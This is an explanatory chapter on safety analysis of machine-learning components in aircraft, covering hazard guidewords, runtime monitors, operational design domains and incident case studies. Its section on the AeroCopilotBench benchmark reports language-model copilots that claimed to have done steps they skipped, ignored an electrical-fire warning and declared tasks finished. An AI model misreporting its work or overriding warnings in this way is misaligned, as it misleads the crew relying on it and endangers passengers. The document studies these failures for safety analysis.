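To list the technical failure modes of a learned component, the analyst first writes down each output it sends to the rest of the aircraft, what uses that output and how often it should arrive. The analyst then works through the ways each output could differ from what the aircraft needs. For example, the runway camera's only output is the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The autopilot uses this distance to steer, and it should arrive with every image.

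### Five guidewords

Analysts of ordinary software look for possible failures using guidewords, each of which suggests one kind of departure from the design. Fenn and colleagues give five from the SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) method: omission, commission, early, late and value. The table applies them to the runway camera and to a second system, which uses a neural network to find No Entry signs in camera images and warns a taxiing crew about them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the sign detector as a worked example.

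| Guideword | Runway camera on approach | Sign detector during taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No position arrives | No warning at a No Entry sign |
| Commission | A position arrives when no runway is in view | A warning where there is no sign |
| Early | A position arrives while the aircraft is still turning towards the runway | A warning about a sign too far away to matter yet |
| Late | The position describes where the aircraft was a second ago | A warning when the aircraft can no longer stop in time |
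| Value | The position is eight metres too far left | A No Entry sign reported as some other sign |

Some of these failure modes, such as a late warning, can be quantified. At Pai's maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres a second. It travels 46 metres if the pilot takes three seconds to react, then another 20 under the hardest braking. If the detector has to find the sign at 85 metres, about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, are left for the warning. A warning that takes longer is late and has practically the same effect as an omission.

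Fenn and colleagues suspect that AI needs more guidewords, or at least more guidance on using these five, but leave the question to future work. The main problem is that "value" covers nearly every interesting error a network makes, from an error of ten centimetres to a confident fix on the wrong runway. It also does not distinguish one bad image from forty in a row, though the autopilot may tolerate one but steer the aircraft off the runway after forty.

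An analyst can fix this by splitting the row. For the camera, "wrong value" might become "off by more than three metres for over a second, without a warning", with further rows for brief errors, errors that come with a warning and errors that a second camera would share. Each needs a different remedy. But even carefully split rows leave out outputs that are dangerous without being wrong.

### Accurate outputs that are still dangerous

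Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) drop that assumption in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. A hazard contribution mode is a way that a learned component's output can help bring the whole system into a hazardous state. They sort outputs into four modes, based on whether the component performed as its developers expected from validation and whether the output was accurate.

*Expected and accurate* is the oddest failure mode. The paper's example is a car that keeps its lane using a network that locates lane markings. Roadworkers have removed some markings but left traces. The network correctly measures the distance to these traces, so the car follows the old lane into the neighbouring one. The developers had trained the network to find markings but had not included removed ones in the training data. Similarly, a runway camera could accurately track the centreline of a closed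 runway.

In the *expected with error* mode, the road is normal but small errors in the sensors, their placement and the image processing add up. The network estimates that the lane boundary is farther away than it is, so a steering correction meant to keep the car in its lane moves it across the boundary. The developers expected some error but had not worked out how much the car could tolerate.

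In the example of *unexpected and accurate*, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The drone has learned to bank left because this is often a good way to avoid another aircraft. Then a crewed aircraft appears head-on at short range, and the rules of the air require both to turn right. The crewed aircraft does so, but the drone turns left, which is a good choice by the measure used in training, and the two may collide.

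*Unexpected with error* covers the failures most people would think of first. For example, a detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake. Smith and colleagues attribute unexpected behaviour mainly to inadequate validation and to dataset shift (inputs in service that differ from those in training).

The limit beyond which an error is dangerous is separate from the limit in the requirement. Suppose a runway camera's makers say it is accurate to within one metre, the requirement allows errors of up to three metres, and any error over two metres is unsafe on a narrow runway. A 2.5-metre error would meet the requirement but still endanger the aircraft, and an analyst who listed only breaches of the requirement would miss this failure.

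Smith and colleagues therefore want analysts to use their failure modes alongside FMEA, which also lists failures that endanger nobody. The drone's collision-avoidance function failed even though its network did the task it was trained for, so the row belongs in the analysis of the function.

The distinction between expected and unexpected outputs is less firm than the one between accurate and inaccurate outputs, because it depends on what the developers thought to test. An unexpected output becomes expected once someone adds the case to the validation set. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds need different remedies. Developers can prevent many expected problems through the data and the training objective, but unexpected outputs have to be caught in service.

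### Working down into the training process

The chemical industry has used guidewords since the 1970s in hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). A team of experts divides a plant into nodes, such as a pump or a pipe, and combines guidewords with attributes to get deviations such as "less flow". The team then looks for the causes, consequences and remedies of each deviation. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for machine learning in a method called HILLS, which was tried on an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object detector.

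HILLS repeats the analysis at three levels. The system level covers the vehicle's hardware, software and data flows, much as an ordinary HAZOP would. The lifecycle level covers the steps in building the learned component, including collecting data, labelling it and choosing training settings. The inner level covers the network itself, layer by layer if it has about five layers or fewer, and in larger blocks otherwise.

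Some old guidewords have new meanings at the lifecycle level. "Less" and "more" refer to amounts of data instead of water, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). The table shows one of their rows from each level, with an equivalent for the runway camera.

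| Level | Deviation in the underwater vehicle | Cause and remedy | Runway camera equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | No action, so the vehicle wanders off course | No data from the camera; add acoustic guidance | No position, because the camera has lost power |
| Lifecycle | Wrong label, so the detector is less accurate | People mislabel images; check the labels | Less data, because managers stopped the night flights |
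| Inner | Wrong extraction of features, so information is lost | Unsuitable setting in a layer that condenses the image; choose another | Dim edge lights vanish when the network condenses the image |

The first row describes a failure mode, but the other two mostly describe technical sources. Qi and colleagues call these sources latent hazards because they cannot cause harm until they affect something in the vehicle. An analyst who copies a HILLS table into a list of failure modes will mix sources with failure modes again. It is better to keep the levels in separate columns and draw a line from each source to the failure modes it could produce.

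The method for drawing those lines is unfinished. Qi and colleagues suggest matching guidewords across levels, so that "no localisation" at a lower level might connect with "no action" at a higher one, but they concede that this works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a network of probabilities with illustrative numbers. Some of the advice for the inner level, such as using more layers where there are too few, is too general to help much. But they do not expect every team to reach that level, and the analysis can stop once the team has found and dealt with all the hazards at a higher one.

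### Images that set off a failure

To block bad outputs in flight, an engineer needs to know which images tend to produce them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a network that finds the runway in landing images. The paper starts with three established kinds of fault. Interaction faults come from outside the system, such as use in conditions it was not built for. Development faults enter during design and training, and physical faults affect the hardware.

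A network receives only images, however, and most faults leave no recognisable mark on an image. Nobody can look at a picture of a runway and see that a gap in the training data will make the network misread it. Dario and colleagues therefore introduce *data threats*, which are inputs that could cause the network to fail. There are three kinds:

- An image may lie outside the operational design domain. This is an interaction fault, because the system should not be in use there.
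- An image may lie inside the domain but differ from the training data, often because of a development fault such as patchy coverage.
- An image may resemble the training data and still produce an error. The fault behind it may lie in development or hardware, or an attacker may have altered the image in ways that people cannot see.

The same image of a runway at night can be of the first or the second kind, depending on whether the approval covers night landings. A threat does not always cause a failure, because networks often handle unfamiliar images correctly.

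Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each kind. The first uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is within the permitted approach path and attitude. The second measures four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. The third examines values inside the network just before its output and rejects images whose values are unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training. They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The first three columns give percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

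| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Difference from training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the three monitors stopped nearly half of the wrong results, and each mostly stopped different ones, which supports the division into three kinds. But they also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and the error rate among the remaining results fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Rejecting images at random would not have lowered the rate, but the third monitor alone could have achieved most of the reduction.

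In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and changes of brightness. Even under mild noise, the monitor of image properties rejected practically every image, including the 68 per cent that the network had read correctly. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the two monitors that look at the image and the network still let 28 per cent through. The monitor of internal values did worst under the strongest noise, when the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images and the monitor caught only 5 per cent. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, since anything that disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor.

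These figures come from a small network and deliberately simple monitors. The test was also strict, counting a result as wrong unless the predicted box and the true outline of the runway overlapped by at least 70 per cent. Some of the correct results that the first monitor rejected lay outside the permitted approach anyway. Better engineering should improve these figures, but Dario and colleagues judge that such monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

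### A runway-alignment system traced from network to aircraft

The analyst still has to connect the network's failures to their effects on the aircraft. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study written by GE engineers for the FAA, does this for a hypothetical system that keeps the aircraft's nose pointing along the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and each wing, feed three separate networks, and each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. A flight management computer combines the estimates and instructs the autopilot. Filters are meant to remove abnormal images before they reach the networks.

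The study lists six failure conditions at three levels:

| Level | Failure condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot complete the landing safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot complete the landing safely |
| Perception subsystems | Loss of correction data | No camera and network supplies usable figures |
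| Perception subsystems | Hazardously misleading correction | The combined figures point to a false path |
| Network | Robustness failure | Common noise or distortion, absent from the training data, produces wrong figures |
| Network | Out-of-distribution input | The images have changed, perhaps after a sensor update, so the filter blocks them and no figures come out |

Each level has one row for missing output and one for wrong output, which correspond to the earlier guidewords omission and value. The list has no rows for early or late output, though a correction that arrives a second late could also steer an aircraft off the runway. Paul and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive.

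They class all four conditions at the upper two levels as catastrophic. The input filter blocks strange images, which turns a possible wrong value into an omission. An omission is usually easier to survive, but here losing all three sets of figures is also catastrophic, so the filter helps only while another camera is still working.

The study also changes what counts as a failure of the network. A network will sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has not seen before, and its developers may regard that as acceptable. Paul and colleagues treat any output as a failure condition if it can lead to a failure condition at a higher level of the system. This seems the right choice for an aircraft, because otherwise the table would omit the most likely cause of false steering.

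The study used a public network trained on flight-simulator images of one runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. When trained on images from all conditions, the network had an average squared error four to six times as large at night as by day. The images came from a single simulated camera on the right wing, so the results are weak evidence of how three real cameras would perform. The study is useful for its tracing and for a resulting requirement that the flight management computer announce a failure when the three sets of figures all disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

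### How long an error lasts

A ten-cycle rule makes sense because a single wrong image seldom matters. An aircraft is heavy, and the autopilot can smooth over a momentary jump. Suppose that a hazard arises only after three wrong images in a row, that the camera takes 10 images a second, and that 1 image in 10,000 is wrong. The camera takes 36,000 images an hour. If errors are independent, so that one wrong image makes the next no more likely to be wrong, the expected number of triple errors is

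36,000 × (1/10,000)³ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or 3.6 in 100 million. That would satisfy the FAA's figure for a hazardous failure condition, though not for a catastrophic one. Now suppose that each error is followed by another with probability 0.9:

36,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 2.9 per hour.

The camera's error rate has not risen, but triple errors are now 81 million times as frequent. The figure of 2.9 counts long runs more than once, because five wrong images in a row contain three overlapping triples. Counting each run once gives about 0.29 an hour, or one every three and a half hours. This is still far too frequent for a minor failure condition, for which the FAA's figure is about one in 1,000 hours.

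The second assumption is much closer to how cameras work, because pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, and whatever misled the network in one is usually still there in the next. The value of 0.9 is only an illustration. A manufacturer would have to measure the actual value on continuous recordings of approaches, because it cannot be measured on a shuffled set of test images.

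Pai calculates in the opposite direction, starting with a safety objective and deriving a requirement on the network. This first requires answering Khlaaf's point that a network does not fail at random. Pai treats the images as the source of randomness. Each image has some probability of appearing in service, and the network's probability of failure is the sum of these probabilities over all the images it gets wrong.

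For the sign detector, the safety assessment allows the system to miss a No Entry sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms it if the network finds it in at least 6, so it fails when the network misses 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

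where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. This stays within the objective up to a *p* of about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten is thus good enough, since the chance of failure is then about 1 in 20,000.

This method explicitly assumes that misses are independent, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. If the miss rate stays at one in ten but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the chance of missing the first seven images is 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 5 per cent. That alone is more than 250 times the objective, even though the network fully meets its requirement.

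The same difficulty affects testing. Pai calculates that a maker needs at least 26,393 independent images to show, with a suitable margin, that the miss rate is low enough. A camera taking ten images a second collects that many in 44 minutes, but those images would hardly be independent. Dario and colleagues had 7,868 suitable images from only 27 runways for developing their network. When dividing the data, they kept all images of each runway in the same subset because those images were so alike. For a requirement of this kind, the number of separate approaches or signs probably matters more than the number of images.

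Pai's method still improves on quoting an accuracy score, because it identifies which score matters and how good it has to be. A second requirement should limit how long errors may last.

### Language models as copilots

The failures of a language model that helps in an emergency are harder to list in advance than those of a camera network that repeats one small task, because the model takes dozens of actions, each of which can depend on the last. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected such failures by experiment in *AeroCopilotBench*. They built simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, and wrote 73 emergency tasks from the manufacturers' handbooks. The captain flies while the model reads instruments and sets switches. The model has to recall the procedure from its training because the test supplies no emergency checklist.

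An attempt succeeds only if the model reaches every goal without breaking a safety rule. Twelve models tried each task three times, 2,628 attempts in all, and their success rates ranged from 12.3 to 72.6 per cent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded all three times on only 53 per cent of the tasks. In 1,068 of the 1,604 failures, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left other required steps undone. In another 516 it missed a critical goal, and in the remaining 20 it completed the task but broke a safety rule.

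Yuan and colleagues then read all 557 failed attempts by four of the models and assigned each attempt one or more of six labels.

| Label | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Missing critical steps | Never carried out or mentioned a required step in any attempt at that type of emergency |
| Reasoned deviation | Gave a reason for an action that conflicts with the handbook |
| Acting against feedback | Read a warning, then went ahead or declared the task finished |
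| Execution drift | Listed a step and then skipped it, or claimed to have done it |
| Inconsistent execution | Left out a step that it had performed in another attempt, or undid a correct setting, with no visible reason |
| Misreading the state | Drew a conclusion that the instruments contradicted |

Inconsistent execution was the most common failure mode, in 303 attempts (54.4 per cent), followed by reasoned deviation in 218 (39.1 per cent). Inconsistent execution looks like forgetfulness. The weaker of the four models differed from the stronger mainly in failures without a visible reason. Failures with a visible reason varied much less across the models.

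One attempt at handling a simulated electrical fire shows how several labels can apply to the same failure. The handbook requires the pilot to switch off the standby battery. The model, deepseek-v4-pro, reasoned that the battery should probably stay armed and left it on, so the fire kept burning. The model checked the warning panel five more times and read "ELECTRICAL FIRE" each time, but treated the warning as out of date. It then opened the cabin vents, restored power and declared the task finished.

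In guideword terms, this was one omission followed by several actions that should not have happened. An analyst using the guidewords would not have found the cause, which was reasoning that sounded sensible but was wrong for this aircraft. Yuan and colleagues found such reasoning recurring across models. To starve an engine fire in the Piper, three of the four models closed the cowl flap, which lets cooling air past the engine, although the handbook procedure is to open it. All four models opened the Cessna's vents to clear smoke while the fire warning was still lit.

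A real product would presumably have access to the handbook, and newer models may well do better, so the success rates should not be read as a forecast. The labels are likely to stay useful for longer, and an analyst can use them as guidewords for any system that works through a procedure.

### Monitors, backups and safety nets

Designers can contain these failures in several ways, each better suited to some failure modes than others. With no protection, the learned component's output goes straight to whatever uses it, and the component must meet every safety requirement on the function. Fenn and colleagues think this could be acceptable only where those requirements are light.

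A monitor that cuts off bad outputs guards against wrong values and bad timing. This makes sense only if losing the function is less harmful than a wrong output, but in the GE runway-alignment system the two are equally catastrophic. The monitor must also be able to recognise a bad output. The simplest check is whether a value falls within a plausible range, but an incorrect position eight metres left of the centreline would pass. A more sophisticated monitor can catch more errors but is harder to verify, and engineers use monitors largely because they can verify them thoroughly.

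A backup addresses omission by taking over when the main function stops. Fenn and colleagues describe a basic design in which the main function has to detect its own failure and hand over, but they know of little evidence that learned perception can do this reliably. They suggest reversing the usual arrangement, so that a conventional backup meets assurance level A and the learned component only level C. For the runway camera, the backup might be a radio landing beam, but the small airports where a camera would be most useful often lack one.

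Extra copies of the component guard against a broken lens or a failed processor, but not against a gap in their shared training data. The GE rule raises an alarm when three networks all disagree, so it gives no alarm if all three output the same false line. Smith and colleagues recommend using versions that differ enough to fail differently, with a monitor that detects disagreement. This advice is sound but hard to follow. The models that closed the cowl flap came from different companies, yet they made the same mistake for the same reason.

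Ordinary software could enforce many of the handbook's prohibitions on a language model, for example by refusing to open the vents while the fire warning is lit. In AeroCopilotBench, however, this software would have had nothing to block in 1,308 of the 1,604 failed attempts, because the model broke no safety rule. A plain checklist program that tracks which steps remain would address more of the failures, provided it has identified the right emergency.

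None of these checks handles an output that is accurate but dangerous well. A monitor that compares the drone's left turn with what training rewarded will approve it. Catching the turn requires a last line of defence, which engineers call a safety net. It monitors the whole situation, such as the distance between the two aircraft, and steps in regardless of why the network produced the turn.

A safety net that contains AI needs its own list of failure modes. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, in *A Pilot Study*, tested a cockpit assistant with 23 pilots in simulated versions of fatal accidents. An assistant that gave few but timely alerts greatly improved safety, but a naive version could increase the number of fatal accidents because its language model generated false information. Pai's sign detector is also a safety net. Its failure is classed as minor, and one missed image in ten is tolerable,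 because the pilots are supposed to be looking for the signs themselves. If they come to rely on the warning instead, the severity class and every number derived from it are wrong.

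## Environmental sources: weather, light, terrain and radiation

In aircraft assessments, "environmental" can describe a source of failure in a system's surroundings, such as fog, or harm that the system does to its surroundings, such as noise. Regulators assess this harm in separate reviews. The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), for example, updates an earlier review of a drone test range in Oregon to cover a newer drone model.

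The environment can change what a sensor picks up, as darkness and featureless sand do. It can also put an obstacle in the aircraft's path or disturb the electronics directly, as radiation does. Learned components are especially vulnerable to changes in sensor input that their training data did not cover. Jamming of satellite navigation also degrades sensor input, but it is deliberate, so it belongs with the political sources.

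### Deriving the operational design domain from data

An operational design domain is engineers' description of the surroundings a system must cope with. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that this description has two parts. The *taxonomy* lists the parameters, such as altitude or time of day, and their permitted ranges. The *ontology* sets out how the parameters depend on one another, such as how landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts normally write both early in a project. Many of the ranges are easy to set, but relations that depend on something as complicated as weather can be almost impossible to define in advance.

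Christensen and colleagues therefore build the domain from recorded data:

1. Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one dimension per parameter.
2. Each point gets a bell-shaped score, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wider where recorded points lie close together.
3. The scores combine into one score for any new condition *x*: α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)). If two points each give a condition a score of 0.6 and the others give it nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.
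4. If the data include conditions known to lie outside the domain, the method shrinks the bells that contribute most there until the score is low enough.
5. Recorded conditions held back from the earlier steps then set the threshold for membership, so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions.

A simpler method draws the tightest boundary without dents around all the data, but that boundary also encloses any gaps in the data. Christensen and colleagues tested this by removing a block of conditions from the data. The simple boundary wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the test points in the block. Their own method wrongly accepted 4 per cent, which fell to 0.6 per cent after they marked the block as off limits.

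They also tried the method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions it accepted were inside the true domain. However, with a threshold meant to exclude 10 per cent of valid conditions, it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid conditions for one system and 46 per cent for the other. The 10 per cent figure applies only to conditions that resemble the recordings, which missed large parts of both domains.

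The result shows where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. For the runway camera, nine nights of images would probably have left most dark approaches outside the domain, a useful warning before the evening service began. But hundreds of recorded dark approaches would count as inside the domain even if the camera had been wrong on all of them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat proving safety within the domain as a separate task. The method also can't include a parameter that nobody recorded.

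### Excluded, rare and undescribed conditions

A condition that causes trouble may lie outside the domain, occur rarely inside it, or be one nobody thought to describe. Snow on the runway could be any of these, depending on what the camera's makers wrote down and what data they collected.

If the approval excludes snow, the investigator should ask why the camera was in use and whether anything could have alerted the crew. If the approval covers snow but it snows at the airport two days a year, the investigator should ask whether the maker collected enough examples. An average score would hide the gap, just as it can hide failures at night.

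If nobody considered snow, the crew had no limit to respect and the network was probably never tested in it. A specification can also omit a combination of conditions. It can list time of day and cloud cover, each with a sensible range, and still miss the effect of a low sun in a clear sky. This happened with an experimental Boeing system.

### What drove TaxiNet off the centreline

TaxiNet steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a controller written by engineers turns these estimates into steering. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator with VerifAI, a set of software tools that searches for conditions in which a system fails. Boeing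 did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had trained the network on, so they did not know where to expect gaps in the training data.

The tests varied the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, the amount of rain and the cloud conditions, from clear to stormy. The aircraft started up to 2,000 metres along the runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. It then had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. In more than 4,000 random runs, it met this requirement 55 per cent of the time and left the runway in 9 per cent.

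The tests gave awkward starting positions as much weight as easy ones, so these figures do not predict a failure rate in service. They are more useful for finding which conditions matter. The software recorded how far each run was from breaking the requirement, and the researchers plotted this margin against each condition.

TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. At 8 am it did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky, although the runway was bright and easy to see.

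The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. In another test, they replayed failed cases but gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. The controller met the requirement in all of them, so the fault was in the network rather than the steering.

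No one had listed shadows as a parameter. The researchers found them because the simulator draws shadows and because they had varied time and cloud together. More runs would not have revealed a condition missing from both the list and the simulator.

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions with the same number of images as the original.

| Version | Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
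|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's selection | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random | Drawn at random from the full range of test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread | Spaced evenly over the same range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted | Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the crossing was harder to fix. With the weighted images, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse along the rest of the runway than with the other two retrained versions. Separately, the researchers continued training the random version after adding 20 per cent more images, all from around the crossing, and its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Adding examples of a known failure can make a network worse elsewhere, so the maker has to repeat all the tests after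 each repair.

Fremont and colleagues say that failing 14 per cent of runs is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for service. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) uses simulated runs of a similar taxiing network, in clear and overcast weather between 7:30 am and 2 pm, to build a model that estimates the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline. If the model's inputs are unlike the data used to build it, it spreads the probability evenly over all positions, which indicates that the aircraft's position is unknown.

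Both studies date from 2020, so their success rates are weak evidence of what a network trained today could do. But light is still a problem in more recent work, since the much smaller network in the GE engineers' 2026 study also did far worse at night.

### A Mars helicopter over blank sand

Real accidents provide better evidence of how surroundings cause failures than simulations do, but the best-documented aerospace cases mostly involve conventional software. One is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew on Mars from 2021 until a hard landing on 18 January 2024 broke its rotor blades. It worked out its motion using a downward-facing camera and an algorithm that followed rocks and ridges from one image to the next. *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter, describes this method without mentioning a learned component.

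Engineers had designed the navigation system of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for flat, pebbly ground and up to five flights. On its 72nd flight, the helicopter flew over steep and nearly featureless sand ripples. About 20 seconds after take-off, the system could no longer find enough features to follow, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). The helicopter probably touched down on a slope while moving quickly sideways, and the jolt overloaded the blades. The investigators call this the most likely of several possible explanations.

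By Flight 72, the sand was a known problem as well as an excluded condition. The navigation system had begun to have trouble on Flight 70, and on Flight 71 it forced an emergency landing at a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres a second, five times the design limit, as SpaceNews reported from the engineers' briefing. Flight 72 was a short hop to help the team work out where the helicopter was after that landing.

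### Delivery drones, rain and a crane

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in mid-air at the Oregon test range, four minutes apart. The drones were flying in light rain, according to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report based on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A software update had made their lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, more prone to false readings in rain. These readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software stopped the propellers at heights of 66 and about 56 metres.

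The later findings don't fit this account well. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB found in its final report that there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause statement for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, cites a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update and doesn't mention weather. An analyst should follow the final finding, code the update as a technical source and mark rain as disputed.

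The machine-written summary in *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the incident to an "AI malfunction" that misread rain. The investigators' probable cause does not identify a machine-learning component. Anyone who counts AI failures from such summaries may therefore misclassify a conventional fault as a machine-learning failure and record the wrong trigger.

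The Bloomberg report also said that the MK30 lacks the two metal switches that closed on contact with the ground in the previous model. That model registered a landing only if two of its three sensors detected one. People familiar with the design said the switches might have prevented the crashes, but Amazon called this misleading and said it had replicated their function in other ways. For this drone, dust is a better-supported environmental source of failure than rain. Amazon itself found that dust in Arizona could disturb the altitude readings, and it paused deliveries in January 2025 until it had changed the system.

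On 1 October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to the official record, as copied by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstacles at about 6:58 am. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. The first drone hit the crane at 9:49. The second left the delivery centre seven minutes later, at 9:56, and hit the crane about two minutes after that. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane reached about 197 feet.

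Investigators had not given a probable cause in this factual report, and it is unclear from the record whether either drone's own sensors detected the crane. Still, anyone planning low flights over a growing town could have expected a crane to appear between two scans five hours apart.

### Radiation in flight computers

A fast-moving particle from space can strike a memory chip and turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a *single event upset*. It leaves no permanent damage, so a later inspection may find nothing wrong with the computer.

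On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down in cruise. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigation authority. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports, citing the NTSB's preliminary report, that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, in smooth air, but that 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries. The BEA reports that the movement probably occurred as control passed between two of the computers that operate the elevators and ailerons. These computers run conventional software with no learned component.

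According to AirInsight, Airbus said intense solar radiation might corrupt flight-control data and identified one vulnerable combination of hardware and software. European regulators issued an emergency order to deal with the affected computers. Thompson (2026), in *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule*, reports that researchers have since cited the episode as evidence that solar storms threaten aircraft electronics, and have proposed a radiation scale to help airlines decide when to reroute or ground flights.

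The Sun may not have been responsible, however. SIDC's *Single event upset*, from the Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, reports that no burst of solar particles was under way in late October, and most specialists it cites consider a cosmic ray from elsewhere more likely. A warning scale can help with solar storms, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, so the computer itself has to be protected against them. Radiation of any kind is still only a suspected trigger.

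The same kind of upset could affect a learned component, since a network's parameters are numbers in memory. If a parameter of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit format, flipping its least significant bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which would make no practical difference, but flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin every later calculation. Memory that detects and corrects flipped bits protects a network as well as it protects other software. More training data would not provide this protection. Radiation-hardened parts are not always necessary, though. Ingenuity ran on ordinary mobile-phone processors, which were still working after nearly four years.

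### A rule for coding

"Weather" or "terrain" alone is seldom an adequate entry, because aircraft have to operate in both. A workable rule is to record the condition as the environmental trigger and then ask how the operational design domain dealt with it:

- If the condition was foreseeable and the domain left it out by oversight, record the omission as an organisational source.
- If the domain excluded it on purpose, record whatever allowed the system to operate there anyway.
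- If the domain included it, look for a technical source, such as thin training data or a vulnerable computer, and then for the reason nobody corrected it.
- If nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, record the environment as the source and note what was not known.

Almost any condition looks foreseeable after an accident, so an analyst who calls one foreseeable should be able to point to evidence from before the failure, such as an earlier incident, a weather record or an engineer's warning. For Ingenuity, Flights 70 and 71 provide that evidence.

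| Case | Learned component | Environmental trigger | Other source to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, simulated, 2020 | Yes, and its estimates caused the failures | Dim light, shadow, a crossing runway | Technical: training images that covered these conditions poorly |
| Ingenuity, January 2024 | None described | Featureless sand | Organisational: flights continued over ground outside the design |
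| MK30 power loss, December 2024 | None identified | Rain, disputed | Technical: the software update |
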